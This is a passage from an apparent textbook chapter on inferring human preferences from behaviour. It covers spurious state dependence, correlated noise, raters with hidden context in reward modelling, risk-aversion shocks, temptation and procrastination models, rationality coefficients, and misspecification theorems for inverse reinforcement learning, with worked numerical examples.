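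### Lasting tastes that look like habits

If shocks are new at every choice, what someone did yesterday says nothing about today once the observer knows the state. Suppose half of a town's commuters prefer the train and half prefer the car, and everyone takes their favourite on 88% of days. Nobody has habits, and each day's shocks are independent. An observer who pools the logs and cannot see who prefers what will find that people who took the train yesterday take it today with probability

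$$\frac{0.88^2 + 0.12^2}{0.88 + 0.12} = 0.789,$$

and the same holds for the car. The log-odds of repeating yesterday's choice are 1.32. An observer who assumes that all commuters are alike will explain this by a habit, or by a cost of $1.32\,\sigma$ for switching. Heckman called this mistake *spurious state dependence* in 1981. It matters for policy, because a week of free train tickets would win over some commuters for longer than the week if they had habits, but would have no lasting effect on these ones.

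A longer history can expose the error. If the only cause were a habit that depended on yesterday's choice, the choice made the day before would not matter. In this town, someone who took the train yesterday takes it today with probability 87% if they also took it the day before, but 50% if they took the car that day.

The repair is to let people differ. With *latent types*, the observer assumes a small number of groups, such as train-lovers and car-lovers, and estimates their sizes and preferences together. *Mixed logit* lets the weights $w$ in the reward vary continuously, with some distribution $f(w)$ across people. The probability of one person's whole record is then

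$$L = \int \Big[\prod_t \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] f(w)\, dw.$$

The product is inside the integral because the same $w$ applies to all of that person's choices. Mixed logit also relaxes independence from irrelevant alternatives, since a person who likes one colour of bus probably likes the other. In 2000 McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that it can approximate any random-utility model as closely as desired. The observer still has to choose a form for $f$, and needs several choices per person to separate lasting tastes from daily shocks.

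In sequential problems this takes a lot of computation, because each type values the future differently and the observer has to solve a separate decision problem for each. Some hidden influences also fade slowly instead of lasting forever. Some methods allow for such correlated shocks, but Rawat and Rust describe those that calculate the likelihood directly as still computationally burdensome. Another approach draws random samples of the hidden shocks along with the reward's parameters, so the observer doesn't have to average over every possible sequence of shocks.

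### Gusts of wind

Correlated noise also misleads a learner that only copies behaviour. Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied this in 2022 for noise that affects an expert's actions over several steps. Suppose a driver is trying to hold a car in the centre of a lane. Each second the driver corrects half of the car's distance from the centre, $s_t$, and each gust of wind $u_t$ disturbs the steering for two seconds:

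$$a_t = -\tfrac12 s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t.$$

A learner that fits a straight line to the recorded positions and actions will find a correction of only one-quarter. The gust that pushed the car to the right a second ago is still pushing it right, so the recorded action looks as if the driver had tolerated some of the drift. If the gusts are independent with variance 1, the position has variance 4 and its covariance with the current disturbance is 1, so the fitted slope is $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = -\tfrac14$. More data would not remove this bias. An observer who used the slope to infer a reward would conclude that the driver minds being off-centre less than they do.

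Swamy and colleagues corrected for this with an *instrumental variable*, a tool from econometrics. The car's position one second earlier can serve as the instrument because it helps to predict the current position but is unrelated to either of the gusts in the current action. Comparing how the action and the current position each vary with that earlier position gives the correct value, $-1.5/3 = -\tfrac12$. Their two algorithms extend this method to more complicated policies and did better than ordinary imitation on simulated control tasks. The learner has to know roughly how long the noise lasts. If a driver always keeps slightly left because they like the view, that hidden influence affects every earlier position too, so none of them can serve as the instrument.

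### Raters with different standards

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons also pools their lasting differences. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell used the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the training data, such as who the person is or which criterion they were told to use. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which scores each answer by how often it beats the others.

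For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each pair gets the same number of comparisons, by raters picked at random. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its win rates add up to 1.4. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so B gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A. The model therefore predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although B loses 60% of those comparisons in the data.

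If nobody had compared anything with C, A would have scored higher than B. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

B may still be the better answer to give, for example if the majority barely prefers A while the minority finds A dangerous. The comparisons do not show this, because each of these raters gives the same verdict however strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree or judged by different criteria. In an experiment, this method detected that a set of chatbot data mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing answers by the low end of their predicted scores also made the chatbot less vulnerable to prompts designed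 to elicit harmful answers.

In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how much average utility people can lose in this way, even if each person's own comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. They found that standard training can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average utility, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

### Shocks to utility and shocks to risk aversion

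Even with one person and independent shocks, it matters which quantity the shock changes. Suppose someone can have £20 for certain, or toss a coin for £10 or £50. Economists often write the utility of an amount $x$ as

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega},$$

or $\log x$ if $\omega = 1$, where a larger $\omega$ means more aversion to risk. A person without shocks takes the gamble if $\omega$ is below about 1.35. The table measures money in units of £10 and compares two ways of adding noise. In the middle column, the softmax rule applies to expected utility, with $\sigma = 0.1$. In the last column, $\omega$ itself varies from choice to choice, by a logistic shock with scale 1.

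| Risk aversion $\omega$ | Takes the gamble, shock to utility | Takes the gamble, shock to $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.02% |

With shocks to utility, the most risk-averse person in the table takes the gamble more often than people with an $\omega$ of 2, 3 or 5. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that this is a general problem with adding such shocks to the usual utility functions. As $\omega$ rises, the utility curve flattens and the difference in utility between the two options shrinks towards zero, but the shocks stay the same size, so the predicted choice approaches a coin flip. Similarly, a very impatient person gives almost no weight to £10 next year or £15 the year after, so the model predicts that they will choose between them almost at random.

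This makes the inverse problem ambiguous. Someone who takes the gamble 25% of the time could have an $\omega$ of 2.1 and value the gamble at about £16, or have an $\omega$ of 5 and value it at about £12. An observer who infers 2.1 when the true value is 5 will underestimate how much that person would pay for insurance.

Putting the shock on $\omega$ avoids this, because a higher average $\omega$ always makes the gamble less likely to be chosen. But this model cannot explain obvious mistakes. If the coin paid only £10 or £15, no value of $\omega$ would make the gamble better than £20, so the probability of choosing it would be zero. Observers can allow for such mistakes by adding a small chance of a random choice. Nathaniel Wilcox proposed keeping the shock on utility but dividing every difference in utility by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst possible payoffs, which stops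 the differences from shrinking relative to the shocks.

### Teachers with different rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia) applies noise to the whole reward function. Each teacher $i$ has weights $w_i = w^* + \eta_i$, where $w^*$ is a common underlying reward and $\eta_i$ is that teacher's deviation from it, and acts optimally for those weights. The noise therefore persists across a teacher's choices and affects all actions that share a feature.

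They prove that methods that match feature totals, such as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy, can do about as well as the average teacher, judged by the underlying reward. When the deviations are normally distributed, the average teacher falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to the number of features times the size of the deviations. With ten features and $\gamma = 0.9$, their formula requires about 266,000 teachers to guarantee a match to within 1 unit of the average teacher's total reward with 95% confidence, although fewer may be enough in practice.

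No method can always do better than the average teacher, even with unlimited data. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case in which the teachers split evenly between three actions, although one is best under $w^*$. A different reward, under which another action is best, produces exactly the same split.

Even when the best action can be identified, it may not be the most popular. In one family of their examples, actions differ in two features, such as the speed and comfort of a journey. A balanced option scores 1 on both, a fast one scores 2 and −0.5, and a comfortable one scores −0.5 and 2. The underlying reward weights both features equally, so the balanced option is worth 2 and the others 1.5 each. If each teacher's weights deviate by a normal shock with standard deviation 1, most teachers lean clearly towards speed or comfort, and only about 22% choose the balanced option. An observer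 using the softmax rule would rank it last, $0.55\,\sigma$ behind the others.

For problems with a single state and normal deviations, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the weights whose predicted choices best match the observed ones. With 500 simulated teachers, the method found the best option every time in a wide range of cases, including many in which that option was the least popular. The simulated deviations had exactly the distribution the method assumes.

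Treating $w^*$ as the right target also requires a view of why teachers differ. Noothigattu and colleagues compare theirs to John Rawls's idea that people share moral rules but apply them imperfectly, as speakers share a grammar but make mistakes. But if travellers differ because some prefer speed and others prefer comfort, the balanced option is a compromise that most of them would not choose for themselves.

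## Systematic errors treated as random noise

Suppose a man sets out each day to have lunch at a vegetarian café and means to walk straight past the doughnut shop on the way. On 80% of the days when he passes the shop he goes in, and he regrets it afterwards. An observer who uses the softmax rule calculates

$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} = \log 4 = 1.386$$

and concludes that he values a doughnut $1.386\,\sigma$ more than lunch at the café.

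The shocks to the two options are independent and have the same distribution, so their difference favours the café as often as the doughnut. The observer must therefore conclude that the option the man picks more than half the time has the higher utility. Suppose temptation adds $b$ to the doughnut's value when he is at the door. His log-odds of choosing the doughnut are then $(u_{\text{doughnut}} + b - u_{\text{café}})/\sigma$, and an observer who leaves out $b$ will count it as part of the doughnut's utility. If the man is really better off at the café by $1\sigma$, then $b$ must be $2.386\,\sigma$ to account for his choices.

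More data would make the observer more confident in the estimate without correcting it, because an error that always points the same way does not average out over many visits as random lapses do. The estimate of 1.386 has a standard error of 0.5 after 25 visits and 0.05 after 2,500.

People make systematic errors when they believe something false, when they give a reward extra weight because it is immediately available, and when they don't think far enough ahead. All three can lead to the same recorded choices, but an assistant would need to respond differently to each, by correcting the false belief, keeping the temptation out of reach, or doing the planning for the person.

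### False beliefs

Tourists in a small town can eat at a café, which is worth 1 to them, or try a noodle shop, which is worth 2 if it is open and 0 if it is shut. The shop opens on 90% of evenings, but the tourists all believe 40%, the figure in an old guidebook. They therefore value the trip at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and with $\sigma = 1$ they try the noodle shop 45% of the time, compared with 69% if they knew the true figure. An observer who assumes the tourists know the true figure infers the value of 0.8 from their choices, solves $0.9u = 0.8$, and concludes that noodles are worth 0.89 to them, less than the café. Watching more tourists doesn't correct this error, because they all rely on the same guidebook.

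Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. Without it, the tourists' choices reveal only the product of a belief and a utility. But an observer who already knew that noodles were worth 2 could work out that the tourists put the chance of finding the shop open at 40%. Rawat and Rust give tennis as a case where beliefs can be inferred in this way. The observer can reasonably assume that a player's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, but must also restrict the form that the beliefs can take.

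### What tennis players believe about their serves

A tennis server has two attempts at each point and can aim each serve to the receiver's left, right or body. In equilibrium, all three directions must give the server the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would gain by using the best one more often. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, using records of professional matches. For each pairing of server and receiver, they estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in and how often the server then wins the point, given the score and the directions of the server's two previous first serves. They rejected equal chances for most of the ten elite pairings they studied most closely.

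They then used these estimates to compute the best serve directions, assuming that the receiver didn't adapt. The table compares the server's estimated chance of winning a game under three sets of directions: the ones he actually used, the best ones for a player who thinks only about the current point, and the best ones for a player who thinks about the whole game.

| Server and receiver | Actual directions | Best for each point | Best for the game |
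|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 86% | 87% |

Across all ten pairings, planning only for the current point lowers the server's chance of winning by at most about one percentage point, while the directions servers actually chose lower it by between 6 and 20. Short-sightedness therefore can't explain much of the loss. Random shocks can't either, because when Anderson and colleagues fitted models with Gumbel shocks, the estimated scale was below 0.1 in every case and usually far smaller, with a win counting as 1. The models fitted the choices mainly by giving the server beliefs under which the three directions looked almost equally good. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players optimise well but are wrong about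 their own and their opponents' strengths.

An observer who assumed the players' beliefs were correct would have to conclude from the same serves that the players like certain directions. But fixing the reward is also risky, because any other mistake in the model can then distort the inferred beliefs. A player might want to save energy for later games, or enjoy winning a point with a bold serve alone, and this analysis would count either motive as a false belief.

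The size of the loss is also uncertain. Earlier studies, including one by Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders with nearly 500,000 serves, found equal winning chances across directions. Anderson and colleagues say their results differ largely because they allowed for the effects of previous serves. When they left these out, their test rejected equal chances of winning a point for only two of the ten pairings. Yet for most pairings they found no significant evidence that previous serves affect the success of the next one. Choosing the best direction from noisy estimates also exaggerates the gain. To check for this, they tested their strategy against randomly altered estimates, and it still did better. But the alterations were centred on the same estimates used to choose the strategy, so the check can't remove all of the exaggeration.

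Players can also be asked what they intend, but their answers may not match what they do. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to mark the spots where they thought it best to aim, then measured where 567 of their serves went. A serve near the line is harder to return but more likely to miss, so the best target depends on how much a player's serves scatter. Comparing each player's first and second serves in four target areas gave 64 cases. The marked spot was riskier than the centre of the actual serves in 57 cases. The actual centres were riskier than the estimated optimum in 44 cases, but they were much closer to it than the marked spots. An observer who relied on the stated targets would therefore have underestimated how well these players chose. However, this was a practice session,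 and some players heard others choose their targets.

### Temptation

The man at the doughnut shop may have no false beliefs about doughnuts, and his ranking of the two lunches may change as he gets closer to one of them. A common model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55 now. But \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30 days, at \$3.44 to \$3.23, so the person prefers the \$110 now and switches to the \$100 when the thirtieth day comes. This can't happen with a constant discount factor $\gamma$, because the ratio between the values of the two payments is then the same from any distance.

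Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this into a model of planning. In their model, an action $a$ that the person would take at delay $d$ has the value

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big],$$

and the person chooses by the softmax rule with $d = 0$. Predicting the later action $a'$ requires a view of one's future self. A *naive* person expects to choose it with the discounting that applies from today, at delay $d+1$. A *sophisticated* person knows that when the time comes the delay will be 0. (Both expect to choose noisily later on and get no benefit from the noise, so these values are neither the hard nor the soft ones.)

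Suppose a doughnut gives a utility of 4 when eaten and −4 one step later, while the café meal gives 0 when eaten and 1.8 one step later. The café is one step beyond the doughnut shop, and $k$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 4 − 4/2 = 2 and the café is worth 1.8/3 = 0.6. With this gap of 1.4, he goes in 80% of the time. From home, three steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 0.2 and the café 0.3, so he prefers the café. Without discounting, the café is better by 1.8, but the softmax observer who sees his choices at the door infers that the doughnut is better by 1.4.

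A naive man leaves home expecting to reach the café. A sophisticated man expects to give in at the doughnut shop 80% of the time if he takes the usual street, so that street is worth only 0.22 to him. A route that avoids the shop but takes one step longer is worth 1.8/7 = 0.26, so he prefers it. Although the two men have the same rewards and discounting, the observer would conclude that the first loves doughnuts and the second enjoys walking.

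### Inferring preferences from a path

The route to a choice can help an observer detect temptation. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice lives in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. She takes the shortest path towards the café but turns off into a doughnut shop. This is a poor path for either goal, because the other doughnut shop was closer and she never reached the café, so it suggests that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she headed there first, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut.

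Beth reaches the café by a longer path that avoids the tempting branch. This fits a sophisticated planner, but if the noodle shop is closed that day, it also fits someone who was heading there without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore jointly inferred the utilities, the person's beliefs, the strength and type of discounting, and the amount of noise. They began with uniform probabilities over a range for each quantity and used Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explained the path.

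They also considered a person who chose a doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. Without time inconsistency, the model infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. With time inconsistency, it gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. On the café trip, the person took Beth's roundabout path, which is hard to explain as a random slip.

To check whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too:

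- 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- 71 others saw one of the paths without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those two.
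- 50 people saw the three trips to the doughnut shops and café, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café.

The last result has a reported margin of 7 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that a majority of people would agree with the model. It does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, since the simulated person had picked doughnuts twice as often. But the judges couldn't know what that person wanted. Their agreement shows that the model resembles everyday reasoning about temptation, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

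### Putting off a task

In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans applied the same idea to procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 and earns her a reward $R$ later. She also loses a tiny amount of utility for each day she delays. A person who discounts consistently will do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

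Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose $k = 1$ and the reward comes a day after the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. Working today is worth $-1 + R/2$ to her, while working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + R/3$. She prefers to wait if $R$ is below 3. On the last day she can no longer wait, and she does the work if $R$ is above 2. If $R$ is 2.5, she therefore puts the task off every day until the deadline, although the reward is two and a half times the disutility of the work.

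Steinhardt and Evans gave this log to two observers. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from softmax noise, and after six days of delay it was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the task, this observer inferred that her choices had been very noisy and returned to roughly its original estimate of the task's value to her. The other observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort.

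### Limited planning

Some people care about the future but don't work out how their actions will affect it. In the kitchen example, washing up lowers utility by 1.4 and an evening beside dirty dishes lowers it by 1. Someone who thinks only about tonight finds washing up worse by 0.4 and, with $\sigma = 1$, washes up on 40% of full-sink evenings. An observer who assumes that this person plans ahead with $\gamma = 0.8$ must explain why they so often pass up the benefit of an empty sink tomorrow. With hard values, the observer can fit the behaviour only by inferring that washing up lowers utility by 2.73, nearly twice the true amount.

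This is similar to assuming the wrong discount factor for Zurcher. But a low discount factor can also be part of what someone wants. Two people might make identical choices at the sink, one because he really cares little about tomorrow and the other because he hadn't thought about it. Only the second might be grateful for a reminder that the sink will still be full.

Errors about planning matter most when the benefit comes long after the effort. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that most logs cover many people for a short time, or one part of a person's life for longer. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed, so an observer with only that record could easily conclude that the student enjoys reading course notes.

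### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour may fit the wrong explanation better than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 actions correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but it may predict fewer than 99 if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal.

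For example, suppose the wrong model gives each day of the boring task a probability of 99.9% and the final action a probability of 1%. Its log-likelihood is

$$99\log 0.999 + \log 0.01 = -4.70.$$

If the right model predicts the details with less certainty and assigns each action a probability of 95%, its log-likelihood is $100\log 0.95 = -5.13$. An observer who picks the model with the higher likelihood will pick the wrong one.

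A shortcut to the goal would expose the mistake, because the wrong model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the task. Testing a model under changed conditions is therefore more useful than testing it on more days of the same work. Steinhardt and Evans argued that even tests under changed conditions may not be enough. They described Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of circumstances, but they didn't think an assistant should therefore offer him cigarettes.

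An economist who follows Gul and Pesendorfer in judging welfare by choices would say that smoking makes Bob better off. Steinhardt and Evans noted a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after careful thought, but said it was still hard to turn into a practical and safe algorithm.

### When a known bias helps the observer

Systematic errors can also make a person easier to understand, if the observer knows what the errors are. To study this, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, each made by changing one part of the Bellman equation. Some simulated people planned too few steps ahead or discounted hyperbolically, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their own control over events, and others cared too much about losses or about the single best moment. One kind chose by a softmax rule.

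In one set of tests, they generated 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They calculated how much probability an observer who knew the person's irrationality would give to the true reward after seeing up to 30 actions. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, all except the bias about gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. They tested several strengths of each bias, and many made inference worse.

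A person who acts optimally reveals little about their preferences when many rewards lead to the same best action. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who wants to change lanes. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever their preference for speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little to them, but goes off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. With four possible rewards, the most an observer can learn is $\log 4 = 1.386$ nats. The seven-step driver revealed 0.004 nats, the five-step driver 0.562 and the three-step driver 0.696. The five-step figure is close to what an observer would learn by finding out whether or not the driver has one particular reward of the four, and the three-step figure is close to what they would learn by splitting the rewards into two pairs and finding out which pair contains the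 driver's.

Chan and colleagues also prove that softmax choice can reveal the reward completely in cases where optimal choice reveals nothing. As in the kitchen example, an observer can infer the strength of a preference from the lapse rate. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, which can only be estimated from a finite log.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues instead gave the observer the usual softmax model, with a rationality coefficient of 10, inference became much worse, and in some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. In one small grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond their planning range. The softmax observer assumed that the person had considered both and inferred that the nearer one was almost as good.

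An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one using the softmax model. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results are encouraging for an observer with good reason to suspect a particular bias, but each simulated person had only one systematic bias, while a real person may be impatient, misinformed and overconfident at once. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task, so that a robot learns more from them, although they tested this only in simulation.

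### The cost of overestimating rationality

The softmax observer in these tests also assumed a fixed amount of noise. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues asked how much an observer could gain by estimating that amount. They measured noise by the rationality coefficient, $1/\sigma$, which many earlier studies had set to 1.

They used grids in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. First they gave a simulated person four known rewards to pursue and estimated the coefficient from five responses to each. Then they inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. They repeated this with three kinds of feedback:

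- In a *demonstration*, the person moves through the grid.
- In a *comparison*, the person picks the better of two paths.
- In an *emergency stop*, the person watches the robot's path and chooses when to halt it.

When the person's choices were very noisy, the estimated coefficient gave much better results than a default of 1 and nearly matched the results with the true coefficient. Setting the coefficient too high worsened the results more than setting it too low did.

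For example, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a commuter prefers the train by 2 or the car by 2. The commuter actually prefers the train but, choosing with $\sigma = 4$, takes the car. An observer who uses the right coefficient, 0.25, then gives the wrong preference a probability of 62%. That probability would be 88% with a coefficient of 1 and 55% with a coefficient of 0.1. More generally, Ghosal and colleagues show that a choice that is worse than the best by an amount $g$ has a probability of at most $e^{-g/\sigma}$ under the true reward. With a high coefficient, a single mistake therefore counts heavily against the true reward.

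They also argue that a low coefficient is safe with an optimal person, but their reason, that the true reward is then always among those that make the choices most likely, is wrong in general. If the person chooses the train, a reward that favours it by 4 makes that choice more likely than one that favours it by 2, whatever positive coefficient the observer uses. With many choices, a coefficient that is too low makes the observer overestimate how strong the person's preferences are. In a single repeated choice it doesn't change the order of the options, so the error matters less if the observer only needs to know which option is best.

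Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases that the observer didn't know about. Estimating the coefficient helped when people were short-sighted or focused on the best moment, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, an observer who knew the bias often did much better. Suppose an observer knew that the café was better for the man at the doughnut shop, and saw him choose the doughnut 80% of the time. The best-fitting coefficient would be zero, since no positive one can make the worse option more popular, and the observer would learn nothing from his choices. This is better than concluding that he prefers doughnuts, but it discards information that a model of temptation could use.

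The observer could also fail to infer the reward when the softmax model fit well. For very short-sighted people, the estimated coefficient was stable from one reward to another and the model matched their behaviour closely, but it did so almost equally well under every reward that Ghosal and colleagues tried, so the observer couldn't tell which was true.

The coefficient also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. A demonstration is a choice among very many paths, so it reveals a lot when the person chooses well. When the person's choices are very noisy, the demonstration will often be an uninformative path, and a comparison between two well-chosen paths reveals more. Ghosal and colleagues found this even when the coefficient was the same for both kinds of feedback. In one simulation, the coefficient was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1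 for both asked for the wrong kind of feedback, which caused much of the harm from its wrong assumption.

They tested the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also compared paths. Estimating the coefficient improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was particularly large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Seven people are too few to estimate the benefit elsewhere, and the slippery controls made demonstrations unusually noisy.

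The method also requires people to pursue a reward that the observer already knows. An experimenter can ask someone to collect red squares in a grid, but can't choose what the man at the doughnut shop wants. When no good estimate of the coefficient is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a low value.

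## How much error in the rationality model the recovered reward can bear

No rationality model describes a real person exactly. Some theorists have proved that a nearly correct model does not always give a nearly correct reward, and others have proved that it does under certain conditions.

### Two standards for a good enough reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The assumed model $f$ turns any reward into a policy, and so does the true process $g$. A demonstrator with reward $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward $R_h$ that would explain this policy if $f$ were correct:

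$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

Skalse and Abate ask when $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$, and they use two standards:

- Under the *optimal-policy standard*, the same policies must be optimal for both rewards.
- Under the *ranking standard*, the two rewards must agree about which of any two policies is better.

The ranking standard is stricter. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the optimal-policy standard should be enough for a machine that can compute an optimal policy. In most complex environments a machine can't, so it has to choose between imperfect policies, and how the reward ranks those policies matters.

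The model $f$ *tolerates* the process $g$ if $R_h$ meets the chosen standard whatever the true reward is. Skalse and Abate also require that the reward recovered using $f$ meets the standard when $f$ is correct, and that $g$ never produces behaviour that is impossible under $f$.

Some changes to a reward are harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. Under the optimal-policy standard, any change that keeps the same actions optimal is harmless.

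Their central lemma says that $f$ tolerates exactly those processes that have the form

$$g(R) = f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ is a harmless change of reward. If a demonstrator with reward $R$ behaves as $f$ predicts for $t(R)$, the observer will infer $t(R)$ or something equivalent to it, which does no harm. Conversely, suppose $f$ tolerates $g$, and let $t(R)$ be the reward that the observer would infer from $g(R)$. This change is harmless because $f$ tolerates $g$, and $f(t(R)) = g(R)$ because the inferred reward fits the behaviour.

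Doubling $\sigma$ changes softmax choices in the same way as halving every reward. Halving the rewards doesn't change their ranking, so an observer who assumes the wrong $\sigma$ still gets the ranking right.

### What each standard model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the optimal-policy standard | Errors tolerated under the ranking standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
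| Boltzmann-rational | Any process that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong $\sigma$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong $\sigma$ |

The lemma explains why the optimality model tolerates no error. Optimal behaviour reveals only which actions are best. A change $t$ to the reward $R$ that keeps the same actions optimal therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so $f(t(R)) = f(R)$. Under the ranking standard, the optimality model fails even when it correctly describes the behaviour, except when there is one state with two actions.

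Boltzmann-rational choices also reveal how much better the best action is than the alternatives. The optimal-policy standard doesn't depend on the size of this advantage, so an error in the rationality model can distort the observer's estimate of it without changing which policies the observer considers optimal.

Other models besides softmax can also tolerate a wrong $\sigma$. In their later work, Skalse and Abate consider any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. If multiplying the reward by a positive number never affected behaviour in such a model, any reward could be shrunk almost to zero without changing the predicted policy. The model would then predict that everyone behaves like someone who doesn't care about anything. A useful model of this kind must therefore respond to the size of the reward, and a mistake about that size usually just rescales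 the inferred reward.

### Applying the results to earlier errors

A Boltzmann-rational observer finds the optimal policy if, in every state, the truly best action is also the most common one. This test separates many of the errors in the previous sections:

| How the person really chooses | Is the best action always the most common? |
|---|---|
| Softmax over hard values, with a different $\sigma$ in each state | Yes |
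| Independent shocks of another shape, added to hard values | Yes |
| Slips on a quarter of evenings, whatever is at stake | Yes |
| Softmax over soft values | Not always |
| Shocks shared by two near-identical buses | No |
| An option that the shopper usually doesn't notice | No |
| Temptation at the door of the doughnut shop | No |

The hallway with one good door on the left and four poor ones on the right shows how soft values can fail. The person went left only 40.5% of the time because they valued having a choice of doors. A Boltzmann-rational observer would infer that the left door is worth 0.386 less than the others, although it is worth 1 more.

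Skalse and Abate describe the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to at least moderate misspecification. That is fair for errors in how the noise works, but not for most of the biases psychologists study, which in some situations make people choose a worse action more often than a better one.

Their theorems do not explicitly cover a noise scale that varies between states, but the answer follows from them. Suppose the train is better than the coach by 1 when a traveller books at home, where $\sigma = 0.5$, and by 2 when they book in a hurry on the station concourse, where $\sigma = 2$. The log-odds of choosing the train are then 2 at home and 1 on the concourse. An observer who assumes $\sigma = 1$ everywhere correctly concludes that the train is better in both places, but wrongly infers that its advantage is larger at home. If an assistant could secure a train seat for only one of two equally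 frequent bookings, this observer would have it choose the one made at home, where the train's advantage is actually half as large. The inferred reward therefore meets the optimal-policy standard but not the ranking standard.

If the person plans for future shocks, a varying scale can also mislead the observer about the optimal policy. In the earlier example of two rooms with two doors each, a person with $\sigma = 0.5$ in the first room and $\sigma = 2$ in the second valued the rooms at 0.35 and 1.39. If each door in the first room were worth 0.5 more, the person would still tend to prefer the second room. An observer who used soft values with $\sigma = 1$ throughout would wrongly conclude that the second room had the better doors.

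### Shocks of the wrong shape

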